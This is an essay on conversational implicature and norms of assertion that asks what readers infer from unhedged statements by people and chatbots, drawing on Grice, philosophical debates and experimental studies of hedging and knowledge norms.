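# What Readers Infer From Unhedged AI Statements: Conversational Implicature and Norms of Assertion

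## Plain statements, hedges and implied meaning

When a person states something without hedging, listeners usually take that person to be sure of it, even when the sentence is only about a bridge or a train time and contains nothing about the speaker's state of mind. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) gave the study of such implied messages its modern form. Philosophers have also studied what people take on when they assert something, which means putting it forward as true and making themselves answerable for it. Both bodies of theory were developed around human speakers. Chatbots now make many unhedged statements, and it is much less clear how far the theories, or listeners' habit of inferring certainty, apply to them.

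Suppose someone needs the opening date of a local bridge for a plaque. She asks a colleague, who replies "It opened in 1932". Later she asks a chatbot and gets the same answer. If the colleague had instead said "I think it opened in 1932", she would probably have looked up the date before ordering the plaque.

A plain statement, also called bare or unhedged, is a declarative sentence with no word or phrase that marks how sure the speaker is. "It opened in 1932" is an example. A hedge is a word or phrase that marks less than full confidence, such as "I think," "probably" or "might." A sentence with a strengthening word, such as "It definitely opened in 1932," is not plain either. Strengthening words can make a speaker seem less sure instead of more. Grice imagines a speaker who, when someone wants to know whether something is true, volunteers that it is certain and lists the evidence. The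 hearer may start to doubt that the speaker is so sure, or may infer that the matter is controversial.

A hedge weakens an answer without changing what the answer is. *Hedged testimony* (van Elswyk, 2022) gives the example of someone asking which dog splooted (lay flat on its belly, legs out behind). "I think the corgi splooted" gives the same answer as "The corgi splooted", but less forcefully. In another conversation, "I think" could be a report on the speaker's own mind, so a list of words is not enough to identify the hedges in a text. Hedges are also vague. The survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17% to 89%. People also hedge for reasons other than doubt, such as politeness to a boss.

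### Three kinds of confidence

The word "confident" can refer to at least three different things here, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

Implied confidence is how sure a reader takes the speaker to be, judging from the statement. The speaker's actual confidence may differ. A colleague who states a fact plainly may be certain of it, or may only half remember it from a sign he once walked past. For a chatbot, the nearest counterpart to the speaker's confidence is backing confidence, the probability the system's internal state assigns to the answer. Researchers can estimate it by, for instance, asking the system the same question many times and counting how often it gives that answer. The chance that the answer is right depends on how reliable the source is on questions of this sort, regardless of how sure the speaker is or seems to the reader.

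An example with invented numbers shows how far these can differ. The colleague is 60% sure of 1932 but says it flatly, so his questioner takes him to be 95% sure. In the past, when he has been 60% sure of a date, he has been right 40% of the time. The questioner's overestimate of his confidence is a failure of communication, which a hedge might have prevented. The colleague is also poorly calibrated, because he is more confident than his record justifies, and different wording wouldn't fix that unless he first learned to distrust his memory.

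Ulmer and colleagues give the standard definition of calibration. Let *ŷ* be the answer a model gives, *y* the correct answer and *p̂* the model's confidence, a number between 0 and 1. The model is calibrated if p(*y* = *ŷ* | *p̂*) = *p̂*. For example, 45 in 100 of the answers it gives with confidence 0.45 should be right. This definition does not cover wording, so a perfectly calibrated model can still mislead people by stating 60% guesses as flatly as certainties.

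### Grice's cooperative principle and maxims

For Grice, conversation is to some degree a joint project. Each party expects the other to contribute whatever the purpose of the exchange requires at that stage, and he called this general expectation the cooperative principle. He sorted the more specific expectations, which he called maxims, under four headings, and he paired each heading with a parallel from practical work:

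- Quality: try to say what is true. Do not say what you believe to be false, and do not say "that for which you lack adequate evidence". (Someone baking a cake who needs sugar does not expect salt.)
- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. (Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects four, and would be puzzled by two or six.)
- Relation: be relevant. (In the middle of mixing ingredients, nobody expects a good book.)
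- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid obscurity and ambiguity. (A helper should make plain what he is contributing and get on with it.)

These standards guide hearers as well as speakers. Allott explains in *Conversational Implicature* that rational speakers who want to communicate will mostly follow them, so a hearer can reasonably presume that they do and interpret their words accordingly.

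A conversational implicature is something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the hearer works out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. In Grice's example, a man beside a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by implicates that the garage is open, or at least may be, without saying so. His reply would be irrelevant if he thought the garage was shut, and the driver has no reason to think him unhelpful. The passer-by can also see that the driver will reason this way, and does nothing to prevent it.

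An implicature can also concern what the speaker knows. For example, someone asks a person who is helping to plan a visit where a friend lives, and he replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." This answer is less precise than the questioner needs, probably because the speaker lacks the evidence to be more specific. He therefore implicates that he does not know which town the friend lives in.

An implicature is not part of what the speaker says, so one can be true while the other is false. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to a party, and she replies, "I have to work." If she doesn't have to work, she has lied. If she does but plans to go to the party anyway, she has misled Alan without lying. Likewise, the colleague who guesses 1932 and happens to be right has said something true, but if his flat tone implicated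 that he was sure, he has also conveyed something false.

### What makes an inference an implicature

People infer many things from an utterance, and most of them are not implicatures. A hearer may be able to tell from a speaker's voice where she grew up, or that she has been crying. Allott describes an employee who puts on a croaky voice, hoping her boss will infer that she is ill and send her home. She wants the boss to draw this conclusion without noticing that she intends it. This is not an implicature, because a speaker who implicates something means the hearer to recognise that intention.

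In the bridge example, if the colleague answers instantly and in a steady voice, his questioner can read those as symptoms of confidence. The missing hedge might be another symptom, or it might be part of what he means to communicate. Which of these it is matters more with a chatbot, because a symptom can be informative even if nobody means anything by it, while an implicature, on Grice's account, requires a speaker who means something.

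Grice also required that a conversational implicature can be worked out by an argument from the words, the context and the maxims. A hearer may grasp it intuitively, but the argument must be available. Otherwise the extra meaning belongs to the words themselves. For example, someone who says "He is an Englishman; he is, therefore, brave" is committed to a link between being English and being brave by the dictionary meaning of "therefore", without any reasoning from the maxims.

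Implicatures can also be cancelled, which means that added words or the context show they were not meant. Barb could have added, "But I might be able to leave early," and Alan would no longer have had his answer. The colleague could say, "It opened in 1932, though don't quote me." At a pub quiz, where everyone is guessing years, even "1932" on its own suggests very little confidence.

Cancellation is a useful but imperfect test for implicature. Allott warns that none of the usual marks of an implicature is fail-safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one awkward case. A speaker who answers the question "Is Tom 65 or blind?" with "Tom is 65" may well implicate that the answer is yes, but she cannot then deny that the answer is yes without contradicting herself.

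If implied confidence is an implicature at all, it is presumably what Grice called a generalised one, which a form of words carries in most settings without any special background. In his example, "X is meeting a woman this evening" normally suggests that the woman is not X's wife, mother or sister. Flat statements likewise seem to suggest confidence nearly everywhere. But such implications can vary a good deal with context. "Some athletes smoke" often conveys that not all do, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that in reply to "Do you know whether all athletes smoke?" it conveys that the speaker does not know.

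*Hedging in Discourse* offers a rival way to describe what the colleague does. On its account, speakers who use declarative sentences signal where they stand towards the content. By default they signal that they know it, and a hedge overrides that default. This fits the contrast between the two replies about the bridge well, but it leaves open where the default comes from and whether a hearer could reconstruct it from Grice's maxims.

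### Assertion, guessing and playing a part

A typical way to assert something is to use a declarative sentence. Benton and van Elswyk write in *Hedged Assertion* that such sentences state how the world is, and that using them commits the speaker to the world being that way. But grammatical form alone does not determine whether a speaker is asserting something. In "If it opened in 1932, it is older than the town hall", the speaker uses the words "it opened in 1932" without committing herself to any date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* entry traces this point to the logician Gottlob Frege, who separated the content of a sentence from the force with which someone utters it.

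What the force consists in is harder to pin down. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, proposes that a speaker asserts a claim when she utters words with that content, thereby presents it as true, and takes on a commitment to it. The commitment has two parts. She is accountable, so others may criticise her if the claim is false. And she owes a response to a fair challenge such as "Is that true?": she must defend the claim or take it back. (Whether she must also know the claim before she makes it, or merely have good grounds, is a long-running dispute.)

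If a colleague says "I'd guess 1932" and is then asked "Is that true?", he can reply that he has no idea and was only guessing. The same reply would be bizarre if he had said "It opened in 1932."

Marsili requires both parts of the commitment because a speaker can take on one without the other. A competitive debater has to defend her thesis against challenges, but nobody can fairly blame her if it is false, since everyone knows that she was assigned that side. Suppose instead that a man at an office dinner says he bets that two absent co-workers are in bed together, although he knows that they had other reasons to stay away. He doesn't have to answer "How do you know?", because he only made a bet, but he still deserves criticism for spreading a falsehood.

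An actor whose character says a bridge "opened in 1932" isn't presenting the date as true, so the audience can't fault him if it really opened in 1934. The same holds for a child reciting a poem that contains the line. A tour guide is a less clear case. Even if she is reciting a memorized script that she never checked, visitors can fairly object to a wrong date, though perhaps they should blame whoever wrote the script. A chatbot's answer resembles both the actor's line and the guide's in some ways.

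### How a chatbot comes to word an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every word or part of a word that might come next. The system picks one, often with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose that after "It opened in" the model gives 1932 a probability of 0.4 and 1931 a probability of 0.3, and spreads the rest over other years. If the system picks 1932, the user reads "It opened in 1932", the same sentence they would have read if the model had given 1932 a probability of 0.99.

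A hedge could convey some of that lost information, but the model produces the words "I think" by the same procedure, based on what phrasing is likely at that point. Ulmer and colleagues trace the wording to the training text, the conversation so far and the later training for helpfulness, which tends to favour unhedged answers. Many current systems write out some working before they reply, which can lead them to express doubt in the reply but doesn't guarantee it. Across five commercial models, the same survey found that words of certainty and doubt ranged from matching correctness perfectly to running counter to it.

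Ulmer and colleagues also describe a March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review test in which chatbots had to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if every hedged answer was wrong, well over half of its answers were wrong and unhedged. Models have changed a great deal since then, so the figures are weak evidence of current error rates, but they show that a product people use can often be wrong while rarely hedging.

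The woman who asked about the bridge got the same sentence from her colleague and the chatbot, which raises three questions. Why does she take her colleague to be sure, when he only told her what year the bridge opened? Does the same inference apply to the chatbot's reply? And if the chatbot's reply doesn't reflect matching confidence, what follows for her and for the people who decide how chatbot replies are worded?

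## How a hearer gets from a plain statement to a confident speaker

When the colleague replies "It opened in 1932", he tells his questioner something about a bridge but nothing about himself. If she concludes that he is sure, she has inferred it from how he answered and what she assumes about him. She can use Grice's maxim of Quality to infer that he believes what he said, and she may use the maxim of Quantity to infer further that he is sure of it.

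### From quality to belief

The reasoning from quality is short:

1. The colleague has said that the bridge opened in 1932.
2. He is cooperating, and nothing suggests otherwise.
3. A cooperative speaker does not say what he believes to be false, or what he lacks adequate evidence for.
4. So he believes that it opened in 1932, and thinks his evidence is adequate.

The hearer doesn't have to consider what else the speaker might have said, and his answer contains nothing odd for her to explain. The driver in Grice's petrol example has more to work out, because the remark about the garage would be irrelevant unless the garage was open. The linguist Gunlogson points out in *De-maxim-izing Quality* that hearers normally infer that a speaker believes what he says because they assume he is following the maxim of Quality, not because he seems to have broken it.

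How confident a hearer can take the speaker to be depends on what counts as "adequate" evidence, and Grice set no threshold. A half-remembered sign may be adequate evidence for a bridge's date in small talk but probably not for a plaque, so the questioner can expect better evidence from her colleague if he knows what the date is for. (Some philosophers think a speaker should assert only what he knows.) Even so, the colleague can believe the date and think his evidence good enough to pass on, yet still be somewhat unsure.

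### From quantity to certainty

The reasoning from quantity starts with something the colleague left out:

1. The questioner is about to order a plaque, so it matters to her how sure he is.
2. If he was unsure, she needed to hear that too, and quantity requires him to give her what she needs.
3. He could have told her in two words, "I think".
4. He didn't.
5. So he was probably sure.

This resembles the textbook inference from "some" to "not all", but in reverse. A hearer told that some athletes smoke infers that the speaker couldn't vouch for the stronger word, "all". The colleague used the stronger form, a plain statement, so his questioner infers that he didn't need to hedge.

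The inference from a plain statement to a confident speaker depends on three premises besides the words themselves, and each can fail. The speaker has to be cooperative, which a salesman with doubts about his product may not be. Hedges have to be available and easy to add, and an online form with a box for a four-digit year has no room for "I think". The speaker's confidence also has to matter to the hearer, and the speaker has to be able to see that it does. A stranger chatting about the bridge at a bus stop has no reason to think anyone cares how sure he is. The inference also fails if the speaker never hedges, whatever his doubts, because the missing hedge then gives no evidence of his confidence.

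The hearer can assume less cooperation than the inference seems to require, because an unsure speaker also has selfish reasons to hedge. *Saying, presupposing and implicating* (Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues, 2018) reviews experiments in which speakers who turned out to be wrong suffered more damage to their reputations if they had expressed more confidence. If false plain statements had no consequences for the speaker, everyone who wanted to be believed would speak plainly, and hearers would stop treating plain statements as a sign of anything. So the colleague may say "I think" to avoid blame for a wrong plaque.

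### What the speaker can take back

Cancellation, the test that the previous section introduced, separates the two conclusions. Here are two things the colleague might add:

- "It opened in 1932, though I'm not certain."
- "It opened in 1932, but I don't believe it."

The first is an ordinary remark. The second is baffling, even though its two halves don't contradict each other. Philosophers call this puzzle Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore. The bridge could have opened in 1932 without the colleague believing it, and anyone else can say so: "It opened in 1932, but he doesn't believe it." The statement is baffling only when he makes it about himself.

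One popular explanation of the Moore sentence treats belief as an implicature of the first half, which the second half contradicts. Gunlogson objects that speakers routinely contradict their own implicatures without trouble. "Most of the students were there, in fact they all were" is fine, although "most" on its own suggests "not all". A speaker can also say "May or Joanna will be there, and perhaps both", but not "May or Joanna will be there, and perhaps neither", because "May or Joanna" means that at least one of them will come. The Moore sentence sounds much more like this last case. But it would be strange to conclude that belief is part of the meaning too, because a sentence about a cat or a bridge would then entail something about whoever says it.

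Grice denied that belief is an implicature. He argued that when a hearer supposes that a speaker believes what he says, the hearer is just supposing that the speaker is observing the first part of the maxim of quality, not using the maxim to extract a further message. It is also natural to say that the colleague expressed the belief that the bridge opened in 1932, but not that he "suggested" or "implied" that he believes it.

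So certainty, unlike belief, behaves like an implicature here. The colleague can say he isn't sure and his answer still stands, but if he says he doesn't believe it, he has withdrawn the answer. Making a statement at all therefore implies a minimum level of confidence, and the speaker can cancel only the confidence implied beyond that.

One reason for caution about this result is that the test relies on people's sense of what sounds acceptable, and some theories of assertion imply that "though I'm not certain" ought to sound wrong. Vollet, in *Certainty and Assertion*, defends the view that a proper assertion requires certainty on the evidence, by a standard that varies with context. On that view, the colleague seems to be admitting that he shouldn't have spoken so flatly. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue instead that assertion requires only belief, and that belief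 requires only fairly low confidence. Even someone who sides with Vollet should grant that "I'm not certain" sounds far less odd than "I don't believe it".

The other is that "though I'm not certain" may be a late hedge, which weakens the colleague's original claim as if he had begun with "I think" and leaves no implicature to cancel. The test shows that the impression of certainty can be removed, but not that hearers form it through the quantity argument. The result would be the same if hearers took declaratives to signal knowledge by default, unless a hedge indicated otherwise.

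Whatever the source of the implied certainty, it is removable, so the colleague can disown it if the plaque carries the wrong date. He can't deny having said 1932, but he can protest that he never said he was certain. Gunlogson describes a similar legal case. A lawyer in bankruptcy proceedings asked the film producer Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had bank accounts in Switzerland. He replied that his company had once had one there for about six months. That was true, but it implied that he personally had not, when in fact he had kept a large Swiss account for five years. A jury convicted him of perjury, but the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction, holding that the perjury statute covers what a witness states, not what he implies. Gunlogson still thinks the answer was deceitful, and she proposes rewording the maxim of quality so that it forbids a speaker to *communicate*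 what he disbelieves or can't support. By that standard, a colleague who knowingly presents a guess as a certainty by stating it flatly has done something wrong, even if the date is right.

### Grice's doubts about quality

The odd case of belief fits a doubt that Grice had from the start. When he first listed the maxims, he remarked that quality perhaps didn't belong with them, because the others apply only on the assumption that it is satisfied. He kept it in the list, partly for convenience, but two decades later he was no longer happy with this. He wrote that "false information is not an inferior kind of information; it is just not information," and he now thought that quality marks the difference between making a contribution and failing to make one.

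Gunlogson develops the doubt into a case for taking quality off the list and treating it as a more basic principle, though she leaves open what sort of principle. When Grice's speaker answers "Somewhere in the South of France", he violates quantity to avoid violating quality. Gunlogson imagines the reverse, where he answers "In Cannes" with no idea which town it is. That answer is relevant and precise enough, but it is uncooperative even if the friend happens to live in Cannes. She writes that when somebody wants information, we don't regard a speculative answer as cooperative if the speaker hasn't labelled it as speculation.

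The point about labelling connects the maxims of quality and quantity. Under quantity, the colleague should give the most useful answer he can, and under quality, he should say only what he can support. If his evidence is thin, following both would lead him to say "some time in the thirties" or "I think 1932". A plain "1932" therefore suggests that he has enough evidence for the exact year.

Quality is also easier to break unnoticed than the other maxims. A hearer can usually see that an answer is irrelevant or long-winded, but she can't directly see whether the speaker believes it or what evidence he has. The guess and the well-supported answer use the same words, so the questioner has to trust that her colleague is following the maxim.

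Finally, speakers can suspend the maxim of quality for a whole stretch of talk. When a joke begins with a philosopher, a computer scientist and a psycholinguist on a desert island, listeners don't suppose that the teller believes in the three castaways. Other implicatures still arise inside the story. If a genie grants the hero three wishes, the audience takes that to mean exactly three. A speaker can therefore prevent the inference to belief by changing the kind of talk, but not by adding a denial to an ordinary statement.

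### What the speaker is in a position to know

Both lines of reasoning lead to a conclusion about the colleague's state of mind. To draw a conclusion about the bridge itself, his questioner also needs what linguists call the competence assumption, that the speaker is well informed on the matter. If she knows that he moved to town last week, she may accept that he is sure of the date and still look it up. The quantity argument also requires him to know how sure he is, since he can only report doubts he is aware of. People can usually tell roughly how sure they are, so hearers rarely check this.

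Goodman and Stuhlmüller (2013), in *Knowledge and Implicature*, tested how much a hearer's interpretation depends on what they think the speaker knows. The study used "some" and number words, not confidence, but the reasoning is similar. In one story, letters to Laura's company almost always have checks inside, and today she has received three. Depending on the version, she says on the phone that she has looked at one, two or all three, and that some of the letters have checks inside. Fifty participants divided an imaginary $100 among the possible numbers of letters with checks to show how likely they thought each number was.

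The predictions came from a model in which the listener reasons backwards from the words to the facts:

P(*s* | *w*, *a*) ∝ P(*w* | *s*, *a*) × P(*s*)

Here *s* is the true state, *w* is what the speaker said, and *a* is how much she has seen. The listener multiplies how likely each state was beforehand, P(*s*), by how likely the speaker would be to say *w* if that state were true.

Suppose Laura has opened all three letters, and the listener starts out thinking one, two and three checks equally likely. "All" would be true only if there are three checks, while "some" would be true of one, two or three. A listener who took the words literally would therefore give three checks three times the probability after hearing "all" as after hearing "some". In a simple version of the model, this makes a speaker who has found three checks three times as likely to say "all" as "some", so she says "some"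 a quarter of the time. A speaker who has found one or two checks can't say "all", so she always says "some". On hearing "some", the listener should therefore give three checks a probability of only 1/9, and one and two checks 4/9 each. But if Laura has looked at only two letters, she can't say "all" whatever she found in them, because the third might be empty. The listener can then infer little from "some" about whether all three contain checks.

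The participants behaved much as the model predicted. When Laura had seen all three letters, they bet far less on three checks than on two. When she had seen only one or two, they no longer favoured two over three. A second experiment, with fifty more people, showed a partial version of the effect. If Laura had looked at two letters and said that one had a check, participants bet more on one check than on three, but not more on one than on two. This makes sense because one letter is known to be empty and the unopened one could still contain a check.

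The main analysis included only trials in which the participant had bet at least $70 on the state of knowledge that Laura's report implied. Many trials failed this check because listeners often credited her with more knowledge than she claimed. After hearing that she had looked at two of the three letters, participants in the first experiment bet an average of about $35 that she knew exactly how many contained checks. Perhaps some imagined that she had found out another way. When Goodman and Stuhlmüller included all the trials and gave the model each participant's own estimate of Laura's knowledge, its predictions still correlated with the average bets at 0.95. So listeners adjust their inferences based on what they think the speaker knows, but telling them that her knowledge is incomplete doesn't always convince them.

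Laura says how many letters she has seen, but the colleague doesn't say how he knows the date, so his questioner has to judge his knowledge partly from his unhedged answer. *Modeling pragmatic inference* extends Goodman and Stuhlmüller's model to listeners who revise their view of how much the speaker knows when they hear what he says.

### How strongly people take plain sentences

*Definitely, maybe* (Degen, Trotzke and colleagues, 2019) measured the difference a hedge makes. Participants read that they were in a windowless room when a friend walked in and said one of four things: "It is raining", "It must be raining", "It is probably raining" or "It might be raining". Sixty English speakers used a slider to rate whether the friend thought it was raining, from "Definitely not" (0) to "Definitely" (1). Another sixty rated how likely they themselves now thought it was. Other scenarios concerned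 cold coffee, dinner and a barking dog. The numbers below are differences from the ratings for "must".

| Sentence | Belief ascribed to the speaker | Listener's own belief |
|---|---|---|
| "It is raining" | +0.18 | +0.24 |
| "It must be raining" | baseline | baseline |
| "It is probably raining" | −0.14 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| "It might be raining" | −0.22 | −0.09 |

Listeners rated the plain speaker's belief about a third of the scale higher than that of a speaker who said "probably", and 0.40 higher than that of one who said "might". They also took "must" to be weaker than the plain sentence, although taken literally it should be at least as strong. This is probably because people tend to say "it must be raining" when they have worked it out from a wet coat and haven't looked outside. Participants also thought the plain speaker was more likely to have direct evidence. German speakers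 gave similar results, rating the speaker's belief 0.19 higher for the plain sentence than for the one with *muss* ("must").

These inferences match how people choose their words. In a companion experiment, forty English speakers were given evidence of rain, such as raindrops outside the window or dark clouds earlier in the day, and picked one of the four sentences to tell a friend. They were more likely to choose the plain statement when the evidence was stronger and more direct. This supports the premise that unsure speakers tend to hedge, although listing the hedges made hedging unusually easy.

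*Evidential uncertainty involves both pragmatic and extralinguistic reasoning* (Fishman and Degen, 2023) offers some evidence that hearers consider what else a speaker could have said, rather than simply learning from experience that plain statements signal confidence. Forty people imagined getting texts from a friend, Taylor, at a crowded party. Some texts were plain, such as "Elliot's suit is beige", and others used "looks", such as "Holly's dress looks purple". Seeing a dress is the best evidence of its colour, so if readers judged Taylor's certainty only by the quality of her evidence, "looks" should lower their ratings little or not at all. Yet they rated her 0.14 less certain on a scale from 0 to 1 when she used it, and the difference tended to be larger for properties best judged by sight. Fishman and Degen argue that readers compare the text with the plain sentence, which would by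 default have conveyed maximal certainty. Because Taylor made the effort to add a word, readers infer that she wanted to avoid conveying that much certainty, and they may also suspect that the lighting was bad.

That explanation assumes the default, so it can't explain where the default comes from. But the result shows that wording matters even without cues from the speaker's manner, because a text message gives readers no steady voice or quick reply to judge by.

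In both studies, each participant saw a mix of plain and hedged sentences, which probably made the contrast easier to notice. The woman with the plaque gets one answer without a hedged version to compare it to, so these figures may overstate how much she infers from the missing "I think".

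## What a speaker needs in order to assert something

Grice's maxim of quality doesn't specify how much evidence a speaker needs. Philosophers have tried to settle this by looking for the norm of assertion, the condition a speaker must meet for an assertion to be proper. If the colleague follows that norm, his questioner can infer from his plain "It opened in 1932" that he met the condition, and the stricter the norm, the more confidence she can infer.

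Much of the current debate goes back to Timothy Williamson's *Knowing and Asserting* (1996), which holds that a rule constitutes assertion as rules constitute a game. Graham (2023), in *Knowledge is Not Our Norm of Assertion*, looks instead for a social norm, a rule that people enforce on one another, however mildly. The two could differ, just as professional basketball has rules against contact that referees rarely enforce. The experiments described below are most relevant to the social norm, because they record which statements ordinary people say they would accept.

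### The rival norms

In this table, *p* stands for any claim, such as "The bridge opened in 1932." The last column assumes that the speaker is trying to follow the norm.

| Norm and a defender | Rule | What a hearer may infer about the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (Williamson) | Assert *p* only if you know *p* | He takes himself to know it, so he is very confident |
| Truth (Weiner) | Assert *p* only if *p* is true | He thinks it is true, but the rule sets no level of confidence |
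| Justified belief (Douven, Kvanvig) | Assert *p* only if you believe *p* for good reasons | He is fairly confident and has evidence to match, but may have some doubt |
| Reasonable to believe (Lackey) | Assert *p* only if it is reasonable for you to believe *p* | His evidence is good, whatever his own confidence |
| Belief (Bach) | Assert *p* only if you believe *p* | He believes it, perhaps for bad reasons |
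| Likely enough (Mandelkern and Dorst) | Assert *p* only if *p* seems likely enough for you to believe it | He may have a good deal of doubt |

Philosophers call the knowledge and truth norms factive because they forbid every false assertion, however good the speaker's reasons. But a speaker with good reasons for a false assertion usually can't tell that it is false. So even under the knowledge norm, a hearer can infer only that the speaker *takes* himself to know. He may do so without being certain. For example, a nervous student can know the date of a battle and still doubt her answer.

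Mandelkern and Dorst think that belief and assertion both involve a trade-off between being accurate and informative. "It opened in the twentieth century" is very likely to be true but too vague to be useful on a plaque. "It opened in 1932" is more likely to be wrong, but it answers the question, and they think the colleague can reasonably say it despite considerable doubt.

The choice of norm also affects how much checking a hearer should do. Reuter and Brössel (2018) point out in *No Knowledge Required* that if people complied with a knowledge norm, hearers could believe whatever anyone asserted unless they had a good reason to doubt that the speaker was following the norm. Under a weaker norm, hearers would have to be more careful.

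### "How do you know?"

The best-known argument for the knowledge norm comes from how people respond to assertions. If the colleague says that the bridge opened in 1932, his questioner can ask "How do you know?", even though he never said that he knew. Turri (2016), in *Evidence and Argument*, notes that "Do you really know that?" is a more aggressive challenge, and "You don't know that!" is more aggressive still. This makes sense if assertion requires knowledge, because the questioner goes from asking the speaker to show that he has met the requirement to denying that he has.

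People also mention knowledge when they prompt or introduce an assertion. They can ask "Do you know what time it is?" as well as "What time is it?", and "Sorry, I don't know" is an acceptable way to decline to answer both questions. Turri also describes an experiment about a wife telling her husband when their guests will arrive. Participants overwhelmingly chose "just so you know" as the most natural way for her to begin, and rated "just so you believe this" and "just so you have evidence" unnatural.

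Igor Douven, who defends the justified belief norm, has a good reply to the argument from "How do you know?". As Reuter and Brössel report it, the proper answer to the question is to give one's reasons. The colleague can say that he saw the date carved on the bridge, and he doesn't have to do more. Douven thinks people use the word "know" here because someone with good reasons for a belief typically does know, or at least thinks he does. Graham adds that nobody who has accepted the reasons as excellent then asks, "But how do you know?"

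So the challenge doesn't settle the choice between knowledge and justified belief. Jonathan Kvanvig goes further in *Norms of Assertion*, arguing that the considerations Williamson cites for knowledge support justification instead. Kneer and Marsili report in *The truth about assertion and retraction* that scholars strongly disagree about which norm best fits such conversational patterns.

The challenge is a bigger problem for the view that speakers may assert anything that is likely enough to be true. If that view were right, the colleague could fully defend an unhedged "1932" by saying "I don't know, it just seemed the likeliest year". That reply sounds more like an admission that the colleague should have hedged.

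### Lottery tickets, a teacher and tomorrow's rain

Suppose a lottery has a million tickets and one winner. The organisers have drawn the winning number but not announced it, and someone tells a ticket holder, "Your ticket lost." The speaker has no inside information and is relying on the odds. His statement has a 99.9999% chance of being true, far higher than the colleague's chance of remembering a date correctly, yet many philosophers think he doesn't know that the ticket lost. Some, including Williamson, conclude that he shouldn't assert it.

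If they are right, a high probability isn't enough for assertion, which is a problem for the likely-enough view and for any version of the justified belief norm that treats good odds as sufficient justification. But a defender of justified belief can say that the odds justify believing only that the ticket *very probably* lost. There is also a Gricean explanation, on which a flat "Your ticket lost" is misleading but doesn't break a special rule about knowledge. The ticket holder already knows the odds, so the statement would be pointless unless the speaker had heard something about the draw, and she will naturally assume that he has.

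Graham notes that even Matthew Benton, who defends the knowledge norm, gives lottery statements little weight, because some people don't find them improper. The lottery examples still suggest that a plain statement can convey what kind of evidence a speaker has as well as how sure he is. Participants in Degen and colleagues' study of rain reports similarly judged that the plain speaker was more likely to have direct evidence.

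Jennifer Lackey uses the example of a teacher to argue that proper assertion doesn't even require belief. Stella, a devout creationist, teaches science to fourth-graders. She recognises that the evidence for evolution is overwhelming, but her faith keeps her from believing in it. She tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from more ape-like ancestors. If this is a proper assertion, belief isn't necessary, and neither is knowledge, since knowing something normally involves believing it. Her pupils could then infer from her plain statement that she has good evidence, but not that she is confident.

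Turri (2017), in *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion*, reports that ordinary people agreed that Stella should state that humans evolved. But they agreed just as strongly that she believes and knows this, so they did not see it as a case of proper assertion without belief. This weakens the example as evidence about ordinary practice, but it may only mean that participants rejected Lackey's description of Stella's mind. It doesn't show what they would say about a speaker they agreed lacked the belief. The pupils can sensibly rely on Stella's statement because it reflects the evidence, whether or not it reflects her own confidence.

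Everyday talk about the weather is the best case for the likely-enough view. Someone who has seen a forecast with a 70% chance of rain says, "It's going to rain tomorrow." Few people would think she had done anything wrong, although she doesn't really know that it will rain. A defender of the knowledge norm could say that she is speaking loosely, or that listeners mentally add "according to the forecast". If asked whether she knows it will rain, she will probably retreat to "Well, it's likely." Van Elswyk and Benton defend the stronger view against Mandelkern and Dorst in *Assertion Remains Strong* (2023).

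Statements about the weather also show that hearers can't infer a fixed level of confidence from a sentence's form. "It's going to rain tomorrow" and "It rained yesterday" are both unhedged, but listeners know that the first is normally based on a forecast and the second on something the speaker observed, such as a wet garden.

### What ordinary speakers accept

Turri (2015), in *Knowledge and the Norm of Assertion*, tested the knowledge norm by varying whether a speaker knew the answer to a question. In one story, a customer asks the manager of a coffee shop whether the coffee is from Colombia, and the manager either knows that it is or doesn't know whether it is. Across four such stories, with 193 participants in the United States, 94% agreed that the speaker should make the assertion when the speaker knew it was true, and 4% agreed when the speaker didn't know.

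Participants may have assumed that if Mallory didn't know, she also had no opinion and no evidence. Turri therefore ran two smaller experiments. In one, Mallory always believed that the coffee was from Colombia, and average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 6, was 5.50 when she knew and 2.53 when she didn't. In the other, she always had evidence, and the averages were 5.69 and 3.19. These differences are big, but Turri didn't tell participants in either experiment that the Mallory who didn't know had a belief *based on good evidence*, which the main rival norm requires.

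A better way to separate the two norms is to ask about a speaker who has good reasons but is wrong. Turri (2013), in *The test of truth*, describes a woman named Maria who owns so many watches that she keeps a detailed inventory. She knows that it is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a 1990 Rolex Submariner, and the inventory lists one. Only 3% of participants said that Maria shouldn't tell her guest she has the watch when they were told the inventory was right, but over 80% said so when they were told it was wrong. In another version, participants chose what Maria should say. When the inventory was wrong, they most often chose the hedged answer that she "probably" has one.

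Kneer (2018), in *The norm of assertion*, got quite different results. In one of his stories, June looks at a station clock and tells a friend on the phone that it is half past five. In one version the clock stopped weeks ago but happens to show the right time. Only 38% of participants said June knew the time, but 95% said she should say it. In another version the stopped clock was wrong, and 65% still said she should. When Kneer asked whether it was "appropriate" or "permitted" for her to say it, 85% said yes.

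Reuter and Brössel retold Maria's story to 213 people and also found that the wording of the question mattered. When asked whether Maria *should* tell her guest that she has the watch, 18.5% said yes, compared with 76.9% when asked whether she was *permitted* to. They tried removing the sentence about the records being imperfect, in case it made Maria's belief seem poorly justified. Turri replied in *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* with a new experiment on 210 people, using his original story and question.

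The table compares how many people approved of a statement that was false but well supported. In the car story, Bob says that his friend Jill drives an American car, unaware that she has just switched to a German one. *Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) reports responses to that story from people in all three countries, who read it in their own languages.

| Study and story | Asked if the speaker "should" say it | Asked if it was "permitted" or "appropriate" |
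|---|---|---|
| Reuter and Brössel, watch | 18.5% | 76.9% |
| Reuter and Brössel, watch, no mention of imperfect records | 62.5% | 87.8% |
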